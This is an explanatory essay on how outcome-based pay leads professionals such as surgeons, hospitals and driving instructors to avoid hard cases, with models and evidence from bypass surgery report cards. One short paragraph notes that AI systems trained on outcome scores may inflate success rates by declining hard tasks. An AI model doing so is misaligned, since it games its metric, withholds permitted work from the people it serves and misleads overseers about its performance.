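# How pay for outcomes leads professionals to avoid hard cases, and what this means for AI agents

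## What outcome-based pay is and where the agent's choice enters

Outcome-based pay is any reward that depends on the measured results of work rather than on the hours or procedures that went into it. A lawyer who collects a fee only after winning is paid this way, as is an employment service that earns a payment for each client who finds a job. The reward can also be reputation, as when a health department publishes each surgeon's death rate, or continued permission to work, as when a licensing body inspects the people with the worst results. In public services, the common name is outcomes-based contracting. GO Lab, a University of Oxford research centre on such contracts, defines an outcome as what changes for an individual because of a service. Under this definition, an employment service's outcome is its clients' sustained employment, not the number of training sessions it runs.

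Economists analyse these arrangements as a relation between a principal, who pays for the work or oversees it, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. Holmström's Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board.

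### Why a principal pays for results

Most clients can't watch a lawyer at work and judge every hour of it, so they can't pay a fixed fee for good work and nothing for bad. They can see whether they won, but winning depends on the judge, the witnesses and luck as well as the lawyer's effort.

Holmström writes this as x = e + ε, where x is the result the principal sees, e is the agent's effort, which the principal does not see, and ε is everything else that affects the result, including errors in measuring it. Beyond some basic level, the agent would rather not put in more effort. A flat wage gives the agent no financial reason to do so, but a payment that rises with x does. The principal therefore gets more effort without having to supervise it, and can also leave the choice of method to the agent, which is a large part of the appeal for governments that buy services from outside providers.

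The price is risk. Because ε moves the result, it also moves the agent's income, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. Holmström's simplest version has the agent receive a fixed sum plus a share α of the result, and the best share comes out as

α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and c″ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort climbs. If luck plays no part, σ² is zero and the agent should receive the full value of each extra unit of result. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the share falls to a half, and if it equals 3, to a quarter. Noisy measures call for weak incentives.

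A principal can also try to remove some of the noise. Holmström's "informativeness principle" states that an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the result provides. One such signal is how ill a surgeon's patients were, because it helps distinguish a bad operation from a bad prognosis. For this reason, risk adjustment corrects a result or a payment for the recorded difficulty of the cases.

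In this model the agent chooses e but has no control over ε. In professional work the agent often has some control over ε, because much of it is the difficulty of the case, and a surgeon, for example, may be able to turn patients away. An agent's case mix is the distribution of difficulty among the cases the agent serves, and selection is any action by which the agent changes that mix. A hard case here is one in which a good measured outcome is unlikely or would take a lot of time, effort or money to reach. This definition leaves out how much the person would benefit, and most of the harm from selection arises because people with hard cases may benefit greatly from being served.

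### Three points of choice

An agent who wants better results on paper can change which cases they take, how much effort they give each one, and what gets recorded. Driving instruction in Britain is an everyday example of all three.

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) keeps the register of approved driving instructors, and in 2021 it began to use pupils' test results to decide which instructors to inspect first. *ADI standards checks* (Great-Rex, 2021), a post on the agency's blog, listed four warning signs: an average of five or more driving faults per test, an average of 0.5 or more serious faults per test, physical intervention by the examiner in 10% or more of tests, and a pass rate of 55% or below. The pass-rate threshold was demanding, because the average for instructors whom examiners could identify was 52%. DVSA later relaxed the two fault thresholds to 6 and 0.55 (*Approved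 driving instructor (ADI) standards check*, 2021, May 2023 update).

According to DVSA's *The test of continued ability to instruct (standards check)*, an instructor who triggers three or more of the four indicators over a rolling 12 months is invited to a check, in which an examiner sits in on a 45-minute lesson and scores it. Instructors who fail three times are removed from the register, according to DVSA's *Your standards check grade*. The agency therefore uses pupils' results to decide whom to check, but removes instructors based on the teaching itself. This is a milder use of outcomes than paying by them.

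Even so, the scheme raised the question of whom to teach. In a comment under Great-Rex's post, an instructor who specialised in anxious pupils, slow learners and pupils with special needs wrote that logically he should now take only "natural" drivers. DVSA replied that instructors adapt their training to each customer and present a pupil for the test only when, in their professional opinion, the pupil is ready. This reply has some merit, because a slow learner who needs and pays for sixty hours instead of thirty need not lower the instructor's pass rate. Another commenter objected that pupils with special needs are more prone to nerves on test day, even if they have reached the standard in lessons. If that is right, these pupils would lower the instructor's pass rate even after the extra hours. The exchange is evidence that instructors were tempted to turn such pupils away, but it does not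 establish that they did.

The principal's eligibility rules partly determine how much room a provider has to select among cases. The *Outcomes Based Contracting Factsheet Series* (2026) from Australia's Department of Social Services describes the trade-off for officials who write such contracts. Broad eligibility brings in more people, and so provides more outcomes for judging whether the service works. But it also puts people who need little support in the same cohort as people who need a lot, and the provider may then prefer those who need little.

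The next choice is how to divide effort among the cases already accepted. An instructor might have one spare hour and two pupils about to take the test. The hour would raise a nearly ready pupil's chance of passing from 60% to 75%, and a struggling pupil's from 10% to 15%. An instructor who cares about the pass rate gives the hour to the nearly ready pupil. The struggling pupil is still enrolled, so a list of the instructor's pupils would not show how the hour was spent.

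GO Lab's *Setting and measuring outcomes*, a guide for people who design contracts, distinguishes "cherry picking" who enters a cohort from "creaming" and "parking" people within it. These terms are not used consistently. GO Lab's glossary lists creaming and cherry picking as synonyms, while health economists use creaming to mean giving easy patients more service than is worth its cost. The distinction matters more than the words, because refusing hard cases and neglecting them can have the same effect on an average. A hospital facing new payment rules, for example, might treat the same patients less intensively, admit different patients or change its share of the market, and each of these can alter average resource use. Ellis and McGuire (1996), in *Hospital response to prospective payment*, developed a method for separating these effects, using psychiatric discharges in New Hampshire under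 Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Finally, an instructor can affect which tests are recorded. A test counts towards an instructor's figures only if the examiner logs the instructor's number. DVSA staff explained under Great-Rex's post that the examiner takes this number from the registration certificate, or "badge", if it is present at the test. An instructor who expects a pupil to fail could therefore keep the result out of their figures by leaving the badge at home, without changing their teaching or their pupils. In *Why we are consulting on making it a requirement for instructors to display their badge* (2022), DVSA proposed making display compulsory and complained that some instructors were not showing their badges. It did not say why, and there are innocent reasons, such as swapping between cars.

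Holmström's lecture includes a model that fits this kind of behaviour. Suppose the measure is x = e₁ + e₂, but the principal values only e₁. The activity e₂ is manipulation, which raises x but produces nothing the principal wants. Tying pay more strongly to x increases both activities. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under daily sales targets opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

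### A surgeon with 100 patients

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients in a year. Eighty have a 1% risk of dying from the operation, and twenty have a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on all of them, the expected number of deaths is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.10 = 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8, a death rate of 2.8%.

If the surgeon refuses the twenty, the expected deaths among the remaining eighty are 0.8, and the surgeon's expected death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%. But if 30% of the refused patients die without surgery, that adds six deaths, and the expected deaths among the original 100 more than double, from 2.8 to 6.8.

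Cutting every patient's risk by a quarter would be a considerable achievement, and it would lower the surgeon's death rate from 2.8% to 2.1%. Refusing the twenty hard patients would lower it to 1% without any improvement in surgery. A principal who rewards the unadjusted rate therefore rewards selection much more than skill. Accurate risk adjustment would remove this particular advantage, because it would compare the 0.8 deaths among the easy patients with the 0.8 expected for them.

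Refusing hard cases also protects the surgeon from bad luck. If deaths are independent of one another, a surgeon who operates on all 100 patients has about one chance in seven of five or more deaths in the year, and about one in twenty of none, with the same skill. A surgeon who takes only the 80 easy patients has about one chance in 800 of five or more deaths. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), a study of published death rates for heart surgery, argues that luck can be a reason to avoid sick patients even when the risk adjustment is right on average, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals do less to build it.

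### Harmful avoidance and justified refusal

The example depends on the 30% figure. Some operations would not help the patient, and a surgeon who declines to perform them is doing the job properly. Judging a refusal means comparing how the patient fares without the operation with how the same patient would have fared after it.

| What happens to the 20 high-risk patients | Expected deaths among the 20 | Expected deaths among all 100 | Surgeon's death rate |
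|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon operates | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| The surgeon refuses, and 30% die untreated | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.0% |
| The surgeon refuses, and 10% die untreated | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.0% |
| The surgeon refuses, and 5% die untreated | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| A better surgeon operates, with a 6% risk | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0% |

With these numbers, refusing to operate leads to more deaths if the untreated risk is above 10% and fewer if it is below. An operation that leaves survival unchanged may still be worth having if it relieves pain, and a patient may reasonably accept some risk for that. Sending the patient to a more skilled colleague is also selection, because it changes the first surgeon's case mix, but it benefits the patient. The first surgeon's death rate is 1% in all four rows where somebody else, or nobody, operates on the twenty patients, so nobody can tell from that rate which refusals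 killed people and which spared them a useless operation.

Dranove and colleagues make the same points about coronary bypass surgery. Shifting operations from sicker to healthier patients does harm if the sicker ones benefit most, but it may do good if surgeons had been operating on too many very sick people. Publishing results may also help steer the sickest patients to the best hospitals. They criticized earlier research for following only the patients who had surgery. The death rate among those patients can fall even as deaths rise among all the people who would otherwise have had the operation, so a fair test has to count the whole group at risk.

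Driving instructors are also sometimes right to refuse. DVSA praises those who persuade unready pupils to put off the test. The delay raises the instructor's pass rate, saves the pupil a wasted fee and protects other drivers, so the instructor's incentive and duty match. They conflict when an anxious pupil could learn to drive with patient teaching but can't find anyone willing to provide it.

Developers train many AI systems on scores for results, and some of these systems can decline a task or hand it to a person. A higher success rate may then come from better work or from attempting fewer hard tasks. Declining is sometimes the right decision, as it is when a surgeon refuses to operate on a patient whom surgery would probably harm.

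## A model of creaming, skimping and dumping

Whenever a client asks for help, an agent who can say no has to weigh the case against the other things they could do with the same time. Suppose the agent receives a fixed fee a for taking the case and a bonus b if it succeeds. If the agent takes the case, it succeeds with probability p and costs the agent c in time, effort and money. The agent may also care about the client, so let v be what helping is worth to the agent apart from the pay. If w is the value of the next-best use of the agent's time, the agent takes the case when

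a + bp + v − c > w

The agent therefore declines any case whose chance of success is below (w + c − a − v) / b. This minimum is higher for cases that take more work, and lower for an agent who cares more about the client.

The principal wants something else. Some clients would succeed without any help, and paying for their success buys very little. Let p₀ be the client's chance of success without the service and B the value of a success to the principal. Then the principal wants the agent to take the case when

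B(p − p₀) − c > w

The principal's rule depends on the gain in the chance of success, p − p₀, but the agent's rule contains only the level, p.

### Two cases and one free slot

Suppose an agent has no fixed fee and no concern for clients (a = v = 0), a bonus of 10, and a free slot that would earn 5 elsewhere. Each success is worth 30 to the principal.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the service | 0.85 | 0.10 |
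| Chance of success with the service | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Gain from the service | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Cost to the agent | 1 | 2 |
| Agent's expected bonus | 9 | 4 |
| Agent's bonus minus cost | 8 | 2 |
| Value of the gain to the principal, minus cost | 0.5 | 7 |

The agent takes the easy case, because 8 is more than 5, and declines the hard one, because 2 is less than 5. The service would have done six times as much for the hard case as for the easy one. The principal would have taken the hard case, which is worth 7, and declined the easy one, which is worth 0.5. The principal expects to pay 9 for the easy case, and 8.5 of that is for a success that would have happened anyway.

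The bonus distorts less when hardly anyone would succeed without help. Almost nobody passes a driving test without lessons, so a pupil's chance of passing after lessons is nearly the same as the amount the lessons raised it. Many jobseekers find work on their own, so a bonus for each client who gets a job mostly rewards a provider for choosing those people as clients.

Whether a bigger bonus helps depends on how else the agent could use the slot. If the alternative is worth 5 regardless of the bonus, any bonus above 17.5 makes the hard case worth taking. But if the agent has a queue of easy clients, the alternative is another easy case, whose value also rises with the bonus. The easy case is worth 6 more to the agent than the hard one at a bonus of 10, and 11 more at a bonus of 20. A fixed fee doesn't help in this situation either, because the agent would collect it from whichever client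 fills the slot.

### Ellis's two providers

For hospitals, a hard patient is often one who costs more to treat. Under prospective payment, the hospital receives a price set in advance for a patient with a given diagnosis, whatever the treatment costs. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying hospitals this way in 1983. In the acceptance rule, b is now zero and a is the price, so the agent turns away patients whose treatment cost, c, is too high.

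*Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (Ellis, 1998) models two providers competing for patients whose illnesses differ in severity. Each provider decides how much service to give patients at each level of severity, and whether to refuse some, given what its rival does. Ellis compared the outcome with the level of service that would be best for society. He defined creaming as giving low-severity patients too much service, skimping as giving high-severity patients too little, and dumping as openly avoiding high-severity patients.

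Under prospective payment, providers cream mild patients and skimp on severe ones. Providers that dump severe patients also skimp. When the payer reimburses providers' costs instead, they give every patient too much service.

A version of the model in Ma and Mak (2019), in *Incentives in Healthcare Payment Systems*, shows why the same hospital would provide both too much and too little service. Better service attracts demand, and each extra unit of demand earns the hospital the price minus the cost of treatment. The hospital therefore improves service for a group of patients until the extra profit no longer covers the cost of the improvement.

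Suppose a hospital is paid 10 per patient, and treatment costs 4 for a mild patient, 9 for a severe patient and 13 for a very severe patient. For 30 per group, the hospital can offer shorter waits and longer appointments, which would attract ten more patients from that group. Ten more mild patients would bring in 60 after treatment costs, so the hospital makes the improvement for them. This is creaming if the mild patients value the improvement at only 20 in total, less than the 30 it costs. Ten more severe patients would bring in only 10 after treatment costs, so the hospital doesn't improve their service. This is skimping if they would have valued the improvement at 50, more than it costs. The hospital loses 3 on each very severe patient, so it does best if they go elsewhere, and refusing to treat them is dumping.

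These numbers also help explain why dumping comes with skimping. Severity usually varies by small steps, so a hospital that refuses everyone who costs more than 10 will still admit some patients who cost 9.90. It makes a profit of only 0.10 on each, which gives it almost no financial reason to treat them well. A regulator who catches a hospital refusing patients should therefore also look at how it treats the sickest patients it admits. But a hospital can skimp without refusing anyone, and poor service may persuade costly patients to leave, which a ban on refusals doesn't prevent. The ban is also hard to enforce because, as *Creaming and Dumping* (Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel, 2014) points out, a hospital can claim that it lacks the facilities for severe cases.

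If the payer covers the full cost of treatment and adds a margin, the hospital has no reason to prefer mild patients to very severe ones, and it also has no reason to economise. In the American research that Ma and Mak review, there was generally less selection under cost reimbursement, but hospital stays were about 25% longer on average. Reimbursing only part of the cost can trade one problem against the other, as a later section discusses.

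However, some of the service that a fixed price removes is waste, so a fall in service after a payment change is not necessarily skimping. American dialysis clinics used to earn a profit on every dose of Epogen, an expensive anaemia drug, and gave patients more of it than necessary. *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes research finding that when Medicare included the drug in a fixed payment, use fell and the programme saved a lot of money.

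The evidence for the model is limited. Ma and Mak conclude that studies find dumping under prospective payment, but generally in small amounts. In one study, American hospitals shortened their average stays partly because high-cost patients shifted to hospitals exempt from the new system. In another, English treatment centres that received the same price as acute hospitals served less complex patients, although centres built for routine surgery might do so for good medical reasons. Ma and Mak call the evidence on creaming and skimping "sparse". Their clearest example is a 1989 comparison of state Medicaid programmes, in which prospective payment lengthened stays for healthier patients and shortened them for sicker ones, as Ellis's model would later predict.

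### Effort moves to the measured task

So far the agent has sorted clients on purpose, but a reward can also redirect effort within a job when the agent turns nobody away. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their leading example is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

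Both can happen in the model. Let M be the value of an extra unit of effort on the tested skills and U the value of an extra unit on the untested ones. Let s be the amount of effort that a teacher withdraws from the untested skills for each unit added to the tested ones. If the tests contain no error, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of tested effort reduces to

M − sU

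If M is 10, U is 8 and s is a half, the reward should be 6 instead of 10. If every hour of drilling displaces an hour of something more valuable, the formula gives a negative reward, so the principal would do better to discourage drilling than to pay for it. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, s is negative and the reward should be higher than M. Errors in the test lower the best reward further, as luck does in the one-task model.

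Holmström and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. The job is worthless without some care. They prove that the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They assume that the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it, so under a fixed sum the builder will divide it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more by finishing sooner but not by taking care, and so spends all the hours on finishing sooner.

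The result is too strong as a description of real builders, who take some pride in their work. But it fits a pattern that Holmström and Milgrom set out to explain. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, even though delays are common and unpleasant. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

For hard cases, the unmeasured task is progress that falls short of the outcome the contract pays for. An employment adviser might spend months helping a client to leave the house, see a doctor about drinking and sit through an interview. If the contract pays only for jobs, this work earns nothing until the client is hired, and in the same months the adviser might have found jobs for three clients who were closer to being ready for work. The adviser therefore keeps the client on the caseload but sees them less often.

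### Risk aversion and small caseloads

A bonus for success makes the agent's income uncertain. Holmström and Milgrom represent an agent's dislike of risk by subtracting half of r times the variance of the agent's income, where r is the strength of that dislike. A bonus b that arrives with probability p has a variance of b²p(1 − p), which in the example above is 9 for the easy case and 24 for the hard one. If r is 0.1, the easy case's value to the agent falls from 8 to 7.55, and the hard case, which was already worth less, falls by more, from 2 to 0.8. These figures are approximations, because the formula is exact only for normally distributed income.

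Strictly, this is a penalty on uncertainty, which is greatest when the chance of success is one half. A nearly hopeless case with a 5% chance of success has a variance of 4.75, lower than that of the easy case. The agent will turn it down mainly because the expected bonus is only 0.5, and risk aversion contributes little to the decision.

Small caseloads matter most when the principal sets a pass mark. Suppose a provider loses its contract if fewer than 80% of its cases succeed in a year. A provider with ten easy cases, each with a 90% chance of success, has a 7% chance of losing the contract. If it swaps one easy case for a hard case with a 40% chance of success, the risk rises to about 16%. For a provider with 100 cases, the same swap leaves the risk at around 0.1%.

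A sole practitioner under such a rule therefore has good reason to refuse even one hard case, while a large organisation can accept one with little added risk. But a large organisation is still at risk if many of its cases are hard. With 20 hard cases among its 100, the large provider expects exactly 80 successes and has a roughly even chance of keeping the contract.

### What limits avoidance

The simplest limit on avoidance is spare capacity. If the agent in the first example has no other use for the slot, w is zero and the hard case is worth taking because it yields 2. Avoidance should therefore be worst where there are queues, and an agent who took everyone in a quiet year may become selective in a busy one without any change in character.

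The agent also has to find out which cases are hard, which takes work. Suppose half the people who arrive are easy cases and half are hard. An agent who takes them all earns 5 on average. An agent who assesses each arrival, takes the easy ones and uses the other slots elsewhere earns 6.5 on average. Sorting is worthwhile only if assessment costs less than 1.5 per person.

Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel built a model in which selecting patients takes effort. In several countries, public hospitals shorten their waiting lists by paying private clinics to treat some patients, and some doctors work in both places. The model examines the common worry that these doctors steer the mild, profitable patients to their own clinics. It predicts that they do so only once they have enough private work to make the effort worthwhile, and that in some cases they never do.

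Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel also consider doctors who work only in the public hospital for a fixed salary. Severe patients mean more work for the same money, so these doctors have a reason to send them to the private clinics, provided that an extra hour spent on steering patients saves more than an hour of treatment. The two groups of doctors steer patients in opposite directions, so their effects may partly cancel out. This is theory, without data on how often either happens, but it shows that a high c is enough to give an agent a motive to avoid hard cases, even without a bonus for results.

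Professional ethics enter the rule through v, the value the agent places on helping a client. Acquatella and colleagues note that medical payment systems based on salaries and fixed hospital budgets often rely on providers' altruism to maintain quality. In the example, an agent who places a value of more than 3 on helping the hard client will take the case. But if there is a queue of easy clients and the agent cares equally about helping each client, v is the same whichever client the agent takes, so it doesn't affect the choice and the agent can still prefer the easy ones.

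The agent might choose differently if it cared about how much the service helps. Suppose it values each additional success at k, so that v is 0.05k for the easy client and 0.30k for the hard one. If the slot is worth 5 elsewhere, the agent takes the hard case when k is more than 10, which means it cares about the client's success as much as about the bonus. If there is a queue of easy clients, k has to be more than 24. The principal values a success at 30, so the agent would have to value it almost as much as the principal does.

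Agents differ in how much they care, and the principal can't easily observe this. In Ellis and McGuire's model (*Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, 1986), physicians who give too little weight to patients' benefit relative to hospital profit provide too few services under prospective payment. According to Ma and Mak, an insurer that knows how altruistic a provider is can adjust the price accordingly, but when it doesn't know, even a mixture of fixed price and cost reimbursement may fail to produce the right care.

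Refusing people can also damage an agent's standing with colleagues and supervisors. Family doctors may stop sending any patients to a surgeon who returns the difficult ones. If the agent would lose more than 3 in referrals by refusing, the hard case in the example becomes worth taking. Acquatella and colleagues suggest that peer review and monitoring by the payer can help maintain quality, but add that countries with salaried doctors or fixed hospital budgets rarely dismiss anyone or close a facility. Reputation helps hard cases only if the people whose opinion matters to the agent know about the refusals, and a published death rate doesn't show them.

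## Surgeon report cards and the refusal of high-risk patients

Much of the best evidence on whether surgeons refuse hard cases to protect their results comes from coronary artery bypass surgery. The surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. The operation is common, some patients die, and deaths are easy to count. In the late 1980s New York's health commissioner, David Axelrod, worried about high death rates after bypass at some of the state's hospitals. According to *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), a review by heart surgeons, the state then built a register of patients' clinical details to compare hospitals more fairly.

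### What New York and Pennsylvania published

A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying, and the sum of these chances across a surgeon's patients is the expected number of deaths. Dividing the actual number of deaths by the expected number gives the observed-to-expected ratio. Multiplying that ratio by the statewide death rate gives the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate. If six of a surgeon's patients die when the expected number is four, in a state where 3% of bypass patients die, the ratio is 1.5 and the risk-adjusted rate is 4.5%.

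New York released these rates for hospitals in December 1990. It released surgeons' rates only after the newspaper Newsday sued for them, according to McLean's article on report cards and bypass surgery. Shahian and colleagues date that release to 1991, while Dranove and colleagues date it to 1992. In November 1992 a Pennsylvania state agency began publishing results for both hospitals and surgeons. Its consumer guide showed whether each provider's death rate was higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, after allowing for chance. Newspapers printed the results and reporters asked hospitals to justify them, according to Relias Media's *Make cardio stats work for, not against you*.

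Most patients reach a heart surgeon through a cardiologist, and New York sent its reports to cardiologists. In one survey that Shahian and colleagues review, 62% of the New York cardiologists who responded said the reports had no effect on their referrals. In a later survey, using data from 2011, 94% knew about the reports but 71% had not discussed them with any patient.

Surgeons took the report cards more seriously. In another New York survey, 67% of surgeons admitted refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of the possible effect on their ratings. They were also more likely to refuse a high-risk bypass patient than an equally high-risk patient who needed a torn aorta repaired, an operation whose results the state didn't publish. In Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on high-risk patients, and 59% of cardiologists said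 it had become harder to find surgeons for these patients.

These answers are good evidence that surgeons had a motive to refuse high-risk patients, but weaker evidence that refusals harmed patients. A surgeon who refused one patient in a year gave the same answer as a surgeon who refused twenty, and other surgeons may have operated on the patients who were refused. Many surgeons also distrusted the reports and had a reason to emphasise their drawbacks.

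### Following every heart-attack patient

Dranove and colleagues looked for the effect in Medicare claims from 1987 to 1994, which covered about 1.77 million older heart-attack patients and 970,000 older bypass patients. The heart-attack group included patients who never had surgery, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on couldn't change who was in it. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient almost always stays in the hospital where they first arrive. Bypass surgery is usually elective, so a surgeon can decline to do it. If the reports made surgeons more selective, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier relative to those elsewhere, with no such change among heart-attack patients.

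As their main measure of how ill patients were, the researchers used hospital spending in the year before admission.

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
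| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Dranove and colleagues subtracted the change in other states from the change in the two reporting states, which removes any trend all the states shared. They also adjusted for differences between hospitals. They estimated that, because of the reports, the patients who had bypass surgery were 3.7% to 5.3% less severely ill. They found no such fall in severity among heart-attack patients.

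Patients also became better matched to hospitals. Heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike in their medical histories, and teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill ones. Among bypass patients, average severity hardly changed at teaching hospitals but fell by 10 to 20 percent at other hospitals. If teaching hospitals are better at difficult operations, this matching was good for patients.

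The reports also changed treatment. A heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of that increase went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. For the sicker patients, who had been in hospital, the bypass rate was roughly unchanged in the main analysis, but fell by about one percentage point when the researchers used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison. The sicker patients' rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery from inside with a balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 8.8%.

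Hospital spending per heart-attack patient rose by about 4%, but the sicker patients did worse. Relative to healthier patients, their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points and their rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points. The death rate among the sicker patients rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the reports took effect, but did not change significantly under another. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

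Yet among patients who had bypass surgery, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. An official who looked only at those patients would have called the reports a success. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to surgeons choosing healthier patients, but their data don't rule out better surgery. The fall was still about one point after they adjusted for whether patients had been in hospital the year before, so selection can explain it only if surgeons were choosing on signs of illness that the claims didn't show, though surgeons do see many such signs. The study also couldn't have detected a one-point improvement in surgical survival by looking at all heart-attack patients. Only about 13% of them had a bypass, so the improvement would have lowered the whole group's death rate by little more than a tenth of a point.

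The measure of illness is also crude. About seven in ten heart-attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, so they all counted as equally healthy. And heart-failure readmissions among sicker patients rose by more than their angioplasties fell, so missed procedures can't explain all of the rise. Dranove and colleagues point to longer delays before treatment and other changes in care that they couldn't observe. Only two states had report cards, so something else that happened there in the early 1990s could also have contributed. The readmission results held after allowing for earlier trends and in a comparison with neighbouring states, but the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

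### The fall in New York's death rate and the Cleveland Clinic dispute

Other researchers thought New York's reports had saved lives. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass fell by 33% among the state's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. Older heart-attack patients there had also become more likely to have a bypass.

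One explanation was that surgeons had sent their sickest patients elsewhere. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) tested this at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart hospital in Ohio. The clinic received about 61 New York patients a year from 1980 to 1988 and about 96 a year from 1989 to 1993. In the later period, 44% of its 482 bypass patients from New York had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of those from Ohio. The death rate was 5.2% for the New York patients and 2.9% for the Ohio patients.

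Critics replied that New York didn't publish anything until the end of 1990, so two of the five years came too early to show an effect. Shahian and colleagues also report the objection that the 482 patients were only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in those years. The increase was about 35 patients a year, compared with about 15,000 bypass operations a year on state residents. At a death rate of 5.2%, about two of those 35 patients would die each year. Even if the reports had led New York surgeons to refuse all 35, the refusals would explain almost none of the fall in the state's death rate.

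Medicare records didn't show a wider outflow either. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. This is good evidence that difficult cases weren't going out of state in large numbers, but the figures wouldn't include a patient whom every surgeon refused. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, Peterson and colleagues cautioned that surgeons might have changed their behaviour after 1992. Their data end about when surgeons' names first appeared beside their death rates, while Dranove and colleagues followed patients for two more years.

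The number of New York bypass patients with an expected death rate of 7.5% or more grew by 73% between 1990 and 1992, while the number of low-risk patients grew by only 11%. Surgeons therefore don't seem to have been avoiding high-risk patients, although some of the increase could have come from hospitals recording patients' other illnesses more fully, which would raise their expected death rates. Fuller recording can't explain why the share of New York's Medicare bypass patients who were over 80 rose from 7% in 1987 to 11% in 1992. But surgeons could have operated on more old people while also turning away more of the sickest patients.

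Statewide averages may also miss a loss of access for particular groups. Shahian and colleagues describe a study of bypass surgery in New York after the reports. Relative to comparison states, the gap in use between white and black patients widened by 2 percentage points, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4 points.

### Massachusetts, California and England

Later programmes produced little clear evidence of avoidance in heart surgery. Massachusetts introduced mandatory reporting for its 14 cardiac surgery programmes in 2002. Medical Xpress' *Mandatory public reporting of coronary artery bypass grafting* (2018) describes a study, led by Shahian, of the state's operations from 2003 to 2014. Patients in shock, emergency patients and patients who had just had a heart attack were less common there than in the rest of the country, partly because reviewers checked these diagnoses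 and changed some of them. Overall, the patients' expected death rate was at least as high as the national rate, and fewer of them died than predicted. Shahian called the evidence for avoidance "conflicting and inconclusive". Massachusetts also restricts the number of heart surgery programmes, which may improve results because each programme treats more patients.

California's statewide expected death rate stayed stable after publication, but Shahian and colleagues report that it fell by about a quarter at hospitals with unusually high mortality. Those hospitals may have refused difficult patients, or cardiologists may have sent these patients to better hospitals.

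In north-west England, researchers followed 25,730 bypass patients between 1997 and 2005, as surgeons' results gradually became public. The death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8% while the expected rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%, and high-risk patients made up a larger share of operations after results were published. These figures show no sign of widespread avoidance, but like the Massachusetts figures, they cover only people who had surgery.

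### Stents for heart-attack patients

The evidence of avoidance is stronger for coronary stenting, in which a cardiologist rather than a surgeon opens a heart artery and usually leaves a small mesh tube to hold it open. Most deaths after the procedure occur among heart-attack patients. Some of them arrive after a cardiac arrest, before anyone knows whether their brains will recover. A patient may die even if the cardiologist opens the artery perfectly, and the death still goes on the cardiologist's record.

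Some American states publish death rates for stenting and others don't, so researchers can compare how similar patients are treated in each. One study that Shahian and colleagues review used Medicare data from 2002 to 2010 and found that in 2010 the odds of having the procedure after a heart attack were 18% lower in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania than in seven states without public reporting. If half of heart-attack patients had the procedure in the states without reporting, about 45% would have it in the reporting states. For patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the odds were 21% lower.

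Massachusetts should provide a better test, because researchers can compare the state before and after reporting began. The estimated odds there were similar to those in non-reporting states before reporting and 19% lower afterwards. But the confidence interval for the later estimate runs from 53% lower to 38% higher, so that estimate alone is weak evidence of an effect.

A separate study compared New York and Massachusetts with six north-eastern states between 2005 and 2011, and included heart-attack patients whether or not they had the procedure.

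| Group of heart-attack patients | Odds of dying in hospital, reporting states compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Patients who had the procedure | 29% lower |
| Patients who didn't have it | 30% higher |
| All patients | 21% higher |

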